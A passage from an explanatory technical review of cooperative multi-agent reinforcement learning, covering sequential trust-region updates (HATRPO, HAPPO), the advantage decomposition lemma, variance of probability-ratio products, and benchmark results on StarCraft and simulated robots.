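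HetDPS can correct a grouping error caused by too little data, but not one caused by a measure that responds to something irrelevant, because later measurements will repeat the error. On MMM2, for instance, the SePS embeddings also reflected where each unit started. The groups still matched the unit types, but using more groups could have split the Marines by starting position.

SePS has more difficulty with agents of the same type that need different roles. In the permutation game, where every agent must choose a different action, nothing in the agents' rewards or observations distinguishes them. If SePS puts four agents in one group without an index, they succeed at most 9% of the time. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest repeating the grouping with trained policies. A simpler safeguard would be to keep the agent index within each group, so that the network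 could still represent different policies for agents that SePS had wrongly grouped together, although their gradients might conflict.

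## Separate policies updated one agent at a time

Separate networks avoid the grouping problem, because agents that share no weights can't pull the same weights in opposite directions. But the agents still share one team reward, and two updates that would each raise it alone can lower it when applied together.

### Two improvements that clash

Kuba and colleagues give an example in which two agents each pick a number and the team earns the product, $r = a^1 a^2$. Each agent draws its number from a normal distribution with a learnable mean and a variance of 1. The draws are independent, so the expected reward is the product of the two means. Suppose the means start at −0.25 and 0.25, and each update moves a mean by 1.

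Agent 2's mean is positive, so agent 1 gains by raising its own mean. Agent 1's mean is negative, so agent 2 gains by lowering its own.

| Update | Agent 1's mean | Agent 2's mean | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.0625 |
| Agent 1 only | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Agent 2 only | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Both at once | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.5625 |
| Agent 1, then agent 2 in response | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.9375 |

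If both agents keep updating at the same time, the next step takes them back to −0.25 and 0.25, and they alternate between the two losing positions forever. If agent 2 waits for agent 1 to update, agent 1's mean is already positive, so agent 2 moves up instead of down.

Whether the updates clash depends on the step size. If both means move by $\eta$ at once, the expected reward becomes $-(0.25 - \eta)^2$, which is an improvement for any step shorter than 0.5. Simultaneous policy-gradient updates therefore still increase the team's expected reward when the steps are small enough, but the larger steps that practical algorithms take to learn quickly can reduce it.

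*Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* adds an example with two actions. The team earns 2 if the agents choose differently, 0 if both choose action 0, and −1 if both choose action 1. If each agent chooses action 0 with probability 0.7, the expected reward is 0.75. With such a teammate, action 1 earns the team 1.1 on average and action 0 earns 0.6. If both agents switch to always choosing action 1 at the same time, the team gets −1. If agent 1 switches first, agent 2 does better by choosing action 0, and the team earns 2.

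These two agents are interchangeable, so differences between them don't cause the clash. Sharing weights wouldn't prevent it, because MAPPO's objective, without clipping, still evaluates each agent's change against its teammates' old policies. The shared policy that maximizes this objective again chooses action 1 for both agents.

### The advantage decomposition lemma

To update agents in turn, an algorithm needs to know how much agent $m$ can add, given what the agents before it now do. Let $Q^{1:m}(s, u^1, \dots, u^m)$ be the expected return when the first $m$ agents take the given actions and the others follow their current policies. With no actions fixed this is the state value $V(s)$, and with all $n$ fixed it is the ordinary $Q(s, \mathbf{u})$. Agent $m$'s advantage is the change when its action joins the list:

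$$A^m(s, u^1, \dots, u^m) = Q^{1:m}(s, u^1, \dots, u^m) - Q^{1:m-1}(s, u^1, \dots, u^{m-1}).$$

Adding these up for all agents gives a telescoping sum, in which every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{n} A^m = (Q^{1:1} - V) + (Q^{1:2} - Q^{1:1}) + \dots + (Q - Q^{1:n-1}) = Q(s, \mathbf{u}) - V(s).$$

The right side is the joint advantage $A(s, \mathbf{u})$. Kuba and colleagues call this result the multi-agent advantage decomposition lemma. It follows that if each agent in turn chooses an action with a positive advantage, given the earlier agents' actions, the joint action is better than the team's average.

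In the game, the team earns 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Two agents choosing at random average 2.5. Suppose agent 1 chooses A and agent 2 chooses B, which earns 1. If agent 1 comes first, choosing A has an expected value of 0.5, so the advantages are −2 for agent 1 and 0.5 for agent 2. If agent 2 comes first, choosing B has an expected value of 4.5, so the advantages are 2 for agent 2 and −3.5 for agent 1. Both pairs add up to the joint advantage of −1.5, but each agent's share depends on the order. COMA gives each agent the advantage it would have if it came last, which is −3.5 for agent 1 and 0.5 for agent 2, and these add up to −3 instead of −1.5.

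The lemma holds for any team value because the proof only adds and subtracts averages. QMIX requires a monotonic team value so that each agent can rank its actions without knowing what the others do. In the lemma, agent $m$'s advantage takes the earlier agents' actions as inputs, so its ranking can depend on them. The agents also don't need equal action sets, because each average is over one agent's own actions.

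Kuba and colleagues suggest that the lemma could also help value-based methods, but this is difficult because an agent acting only on its own history can't evaluate $A^m$ without knowing what the agents before it have chosen. During training the algorithm has every agent's actions, so the lemma is better suited to updating agents one at a time than to choosing their actions.

### From the lemma to a guarantee

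Trust region methods limit how far a policy can move in one update, so that estimates made under the old policy stay reliable. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they move apart. In the product game, moving a mean by 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.5.

For old policies $\pi$ and new policies $\bar{\pi}$, Kuba and colleagues extend a single-agent bound to teams:

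$$J(\bar{\pi}) \ge J(\pi) + \sum_{m=1}^{n} \Big[L^m - C\, D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^m, \bar{\pi}^m)\Big], \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma \max |A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$L^m$ is agent $m$'s expected advantage when the agents before it already use their new policies, summed over the states that the old policies visit. $D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the largest divergence in any state. The penalty is necessary because the new policies lead the team to different states.

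Suppose each agent in turn chooses the policy that maximises its own bracket. Keeping its old policy would make the bracket zero, so the maximum can't be negative. The sum of the brackets can't be negative either, so the team's expected return never falls. If the agents update in a random order, and every order has a positive probability, the policies also approach Nash equilibria. Any agent might come first in the next round, so learning can settle only where no agent can improve by changing its own policy alone.

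### HATRPO and HAPPO step by step

Heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation (HATRPO) and heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimisation (HAPPO) approximate this procedure with neural networks. Each agent has its own policy network, and the team has one critic. A training round goes as follows:

1. The agents act with their current policies and collect a batch of data. The critic supplies an estimate $\hat{A}$ of the joint advantage for each time step.
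2. The algorithm draws a random order of agents and sets $M = \hat{A}$.
3. The first agent updates its policy, using $M$ as the advantage.
4. The algorithm multiplies $M$, at each time step, by the new probability of the action that agent took divided by the old one.
5. The next agent updates with the corrected $M$, and so on through the team. The critic then trains on the observed returns.

The correction in the fourth step lets later agents learn from old data as if it had been collected after the earlier agents changed. It gives more weight to joint actions that the updated agents now favour. Suppose a joint action has an advantage of 2, and the first agent raises the probability of its part from 0.5 to 0.6. The second agent then uses $2 \times 0.6/0.5 = 2.4$. If the second agent lowers the probability of its part from 0.40 to 0.36, the third uses $2.4 \times 0.36/0.40 = 2.16$.

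The correction also replaces the separate terms $A^m$, so the algorithm doesn't have to learn a value function for every subset of agents. It needs only the joint advantage and the probability ratios.

HATRPO and HAPPO differ in how they limit each agent's update. HATRPO maximises the expected advantage while keeping the average KL divergence below a threshold. It computes the update direction from the gradient and the curvature of the divergence, then shortens the step until the objective improves enough on the batch. HAPPO applies MAPPO's clipped objective to the agent's own probability ratio, with $M$ in place of the advantage. It needs only first-order gradients.

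### What the approximations give up

The guarantee applies to updates with exact advantages, exact maximisation and a penalty based on the worst state. HATRPO estimates advantages from samples, maximises approximately and averages over states. HAPPO replaces the explicit limit with clipping.

The theorem doesn't guarantee improvement for steps as large as HATRPO allowed in the StarCraft experiments by Kuba and colleagues. Those experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes $C$ equal to 39,600 times the largest advantage. HATRPO's threshold was 0.06, so a step of that size carries a penalty of at least 2,376 times the largest advantage, while no agent's $L^m$ can exceed 200 times the largest advantage. Such steps may still improve the team.

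The proofs also assume that every agent sees the full state. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* makes this assumption explicitly because the partially observable problem is intractable in the worst case, but the agents it trains receive only their observations or histories.

A Nash equilibrium can be far from the best joint policy. In the three-action game from the QTRAN paper, sequential updates may stop with both agents choosing B, which earns a reward of 0 instead of the maximum of 8. In a symmetric team, a local optimum of one shared policy is already a Nash equilibrium. The theorem is therefore most useful for teams whose agents aren't interchangeable.

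### The wider family

*Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* (2022) turned the procedure into a template. In each round, agents update in random order, and each maximises its advantage minus a penalty for changing its policy. The penalty must never be negative, and both the penalty and its slope must be zero at the current policy. Every algorithm that fits the template has the same theoretical guarantees of improvement and convergence. HAPPO fits because its clipped objective equals the plain advantage minus such a penalty.

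The template also yielded new methods. HAA2C has no penalty and takes a few gradient steps per agent. Its exact update can't be carried out in practice, according to *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Its results also varied more between runs on small tasks. HADDPG reuses old data to train deterministic policies for continuous actions. These policies have no probability ratios, so HADDPG accounts for the earlier agents' updates by giving the critic their new actions. HATD3 adds standard techniques for stabilising the critic and beat HADDPG on all the paper's simulated-robot tasks.

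*Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists poor Nash equilibria among the weaknesses of existing methods. Its algorithm, HASAC, encourages exploration by rewarding agents for varying their choices. The paper reports better sample efficiency and robustness than strong baselines.

### StarCraft results

In their first StarCraft experiments, Kuba and colleagues tested HATRPO, HAPPO and MAPPO on three SMAC maps, and all three methods reached a 100% win rate. They concluded that SMAC was too easy to reveal differences between the methods and that a shared policy was enough to solve it.

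*Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports results on ten harder maps. Seven of these are also in the comparison by Fu and colleagues, who updated all the agents at once when training MAPPO with separate networks. The table gives median win rates in per cent. Those in the second column are from Fu and colleagues, and the rest are from the 2024 paper.

| Map | MAPPO, separate | HAPPO, separate | HATRPO, separate | MAPPO, shared |
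|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 44 | 78 | 75 | 75 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 11 | 76 | 79 | 85 |
| corridor | 82 | 93 | 89 | 98 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 78 | 88 | 99 | 97 |
| 3s5z | 80 | 98 | 94 | 97 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 38 | 66 | 73 | 70 |
| MMM2 | 13 | 89 | 98 | 94 |

Separate networks can evidently do well on these maps, including MMM2, where they had done very poorly in the earlier experiments. Sequential updates may be responsible, but the two sets of experiments also differ in other ways. HAPPO and HATRPO train one critic for the team, while Fu and colleagues trained one per agent. Training lengths and settings may also have differed.

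On SMACv2, which randomises unit types and positions, separate policies seem to do worse than a shared one when the team is larger. On the three maps with five agents, HAPPO averaged 52.5% and shared MAPPO 50.0%. On the two maps with ten agents, HAPPO averaged 22% and HATRPO 27%, compared with 34% for MAPPO. One would expect such a gap when the team's data is divided among ten networks, but the MAPPO runs came from SMACv2's developers, so different code could explain some of it.

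### Results on simulated robots

On the multi-agent MuJoCo benchmark, where each agent controls one or more joints of a simulated robot, Kuba and colleagues found that HATRPO and HAPPO beat MAPPO and independent PPO on every task when the latter two used shared policies, and the margin grew with the number of agents. HATRPO also beat both methods when they used separate networks. This second comparison is better evidence for sequential updates, although HATRPO also limits its steps differently from MAPPO.

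In the later experiments, HAPPO modestly outperformed shared MAPPO on five common robot tasks. On a humanoid with 17 agents, one per joint, HAPPO learned to walk, while MAPPO learned nothing useful. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* attributes MAPPO's failure to interference between dissimilar body parts, which an agent index didn't prevent. HAPPO changed both the sharing and the order of updates, so the humanoid result alone doesn't establish which change mattered.

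A test with two robotic hands comes closer to isolating the effect of update order, because MAPPO used separate networks there. HAPPO got higher rewards on all three tasks, with less variation between runs. But the MAPPO results again came from the benchmark's developers.

The evidence on random ordering is mixed. Both papers found that a fixed order gave worse final results than a random one on a walking robot with two or six agents, as the theory suggests. Le and Ta (2026), in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, saw little difference between fixed and random orders on a six-agent walker and the 17-agent humanoid.

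### The noise in later updates

In a large team, the product of the agents' probability ratios can become so large or small that a few samples dominate the update. HAPPO's clipping discourages each agent from changing an action's probability by more than 20%, but nothing limits the product. If 16 agents each raise the probability of their part of a joint action by 20%, the seventeenth agent's update multiplies the advantage by $1.2^{16} \approx 18.5$. If they each lower it by 20%, the factor is 0.03.

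*Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio* (2026) gives the exact variance of the product in a given state. If $\rho_j$ is agent $j$'s ratio and the agents choose independently,

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\prod_j \rho_j\Big) = \prod_j (1 + \chi_j^2) - 1, \qquad \chi_j^2 = \sum_u \frac{\bar{\pi}^j(u)^2}{\pi^j(u)} - 1.$$

An agent that moves from choosing two actions equally often to choosing one 60% of the time has $\chi^2 = 0.04$. After 16 such updates, the variance is 0.87. If each agent instead moves to 70%, $\chi^2$ is 0.16 and the variance is 9.7. The variance grows exponentially with the number of agents as long as each agent's change stays above some minimum size.

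Le and Ta show how the agents can jointly increase the product of their ratios. In their example, a team earns 1 if at least half its agents choose action 1 and −1 otherwise. Every agent then favours action 1, so all the ratios for that action exceed 1. Le and Ta also measured the effect in HAPPO, scaling the advantages so that the first agent's had a standard deviation of 1. The largest variance reached about 10 on a six-agent walker, about 100 on an eight-agent four-legged robot and over a million on a 17-agent humanoid.

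To fix this, they replace the product of ratios with the smaller of the product and 1. Later agents still give less weight to joint actions that earlier agents now choose less often, but no extra weight to those that earlier agents now choose more often. The variance then cannot grow with the number of agents, and in the experiments it stayed around 1.

This makes the correction incomplete, as the two-action game above shows. Suppose agent 1 lowers its probability of action 0 from 0.7 to 0.5. Agent 2's expected rewards, up to a constant that doesn't affect its choice, are:

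| Correction for agent 1's update | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Full | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Limited to 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

With the full correction, agent 2 correctly moves towards action 0, but with the limited one it still moves slightly towards action 1. The method reduces noise but loses some of the coordination that motivated sequential updates.

Le and Ta prove that their procedure still approaches a Nash equilibrium. After $K$ rounds, the most that one agent could gain by changing only its own policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. The proof uses exact expectations rather than samples, so it doesn't measure the benefit of reducing sampling noise.

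Evidence for that benefit has to come from experiments. On nine multi-agent MuJoCo tasks, HAPPO with the limit performed best overall, and HATRPO did better with the limit than without it on all nine. The limit also removed HAPPO's instability on StarCraft's 27m_vs_30m, but it made almost no difference on small tasks with at most three agents. It also stabilised HAPPO when the agents shared weights, where one agent's bad update affects all of them. Without the limit, some of the shared-weight runs on MMM2 never converged.

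High variance wasn't always harmful, and Le and Ta suggest that it sometimes helps exploration. To increase the variance, they collected less data per update. The limited version beat HAPPO on five of six tasks with half as many parallel simulations, but on only four with a quarter as many.

These experiments also included MAPPO with separate networks in the same code, so they are a useful check on the earlier claims. MAPPO did slightly better than either version of HAPPO on 27m_vs_30m, where the chain of ratios is longest, and worse on the mixed map 3s5z_vs_3s6z. On the robot tasks, HATRPO was comparable to MAPPO only with the limit, which is hard to reconcile with the clear win that Kuba and colleagues reported. Updating agents in sequence doesn't reliably beat updating them all at once, at least when the product of ratios is noisy.

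### What separate sequential updates cost

A team of $n$ agents needs $n$ policy networks, and each learns only from its own agent's data. In the robot experiments, each update used 4,000 time steps, so each of the humanoid's 17 networks trained on 4,000 examples, while MAPPO's shared network trained on all 68,000.

The extra computing time was small. The table gives times in seconds for a million time steps, as measured in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

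| Robot | Agents | HAPPO, policy updates | Shared MAPPO, policy updates | HAPPO, whole run | Shared MAPPO, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 2 | 8.6 | 4.9 | 203 | 198 |
| Half-cheetah | 6 | 25.3 | 12.3 | 451 | 441 |
| Humanoid | 17 | 76.7 | 71.3 | 912 | 988 |

HAPPO's updates took up to about twice as long, but most of each run was spent on other work, such as simulating the robot. Over ten million steps on two other tests, HAPPO took about 8% more time in total. This percentage would be higher with a faster simulator or bigger networks.

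This comparison also leaves out parallel training. Separate networks that update simultaneously can each train on their own processor, so with 17 processors the humanoid's updates could take about 4.5 seconds instead of 77. HAPPO can't do this because each agent has to wait for the one before it to update.
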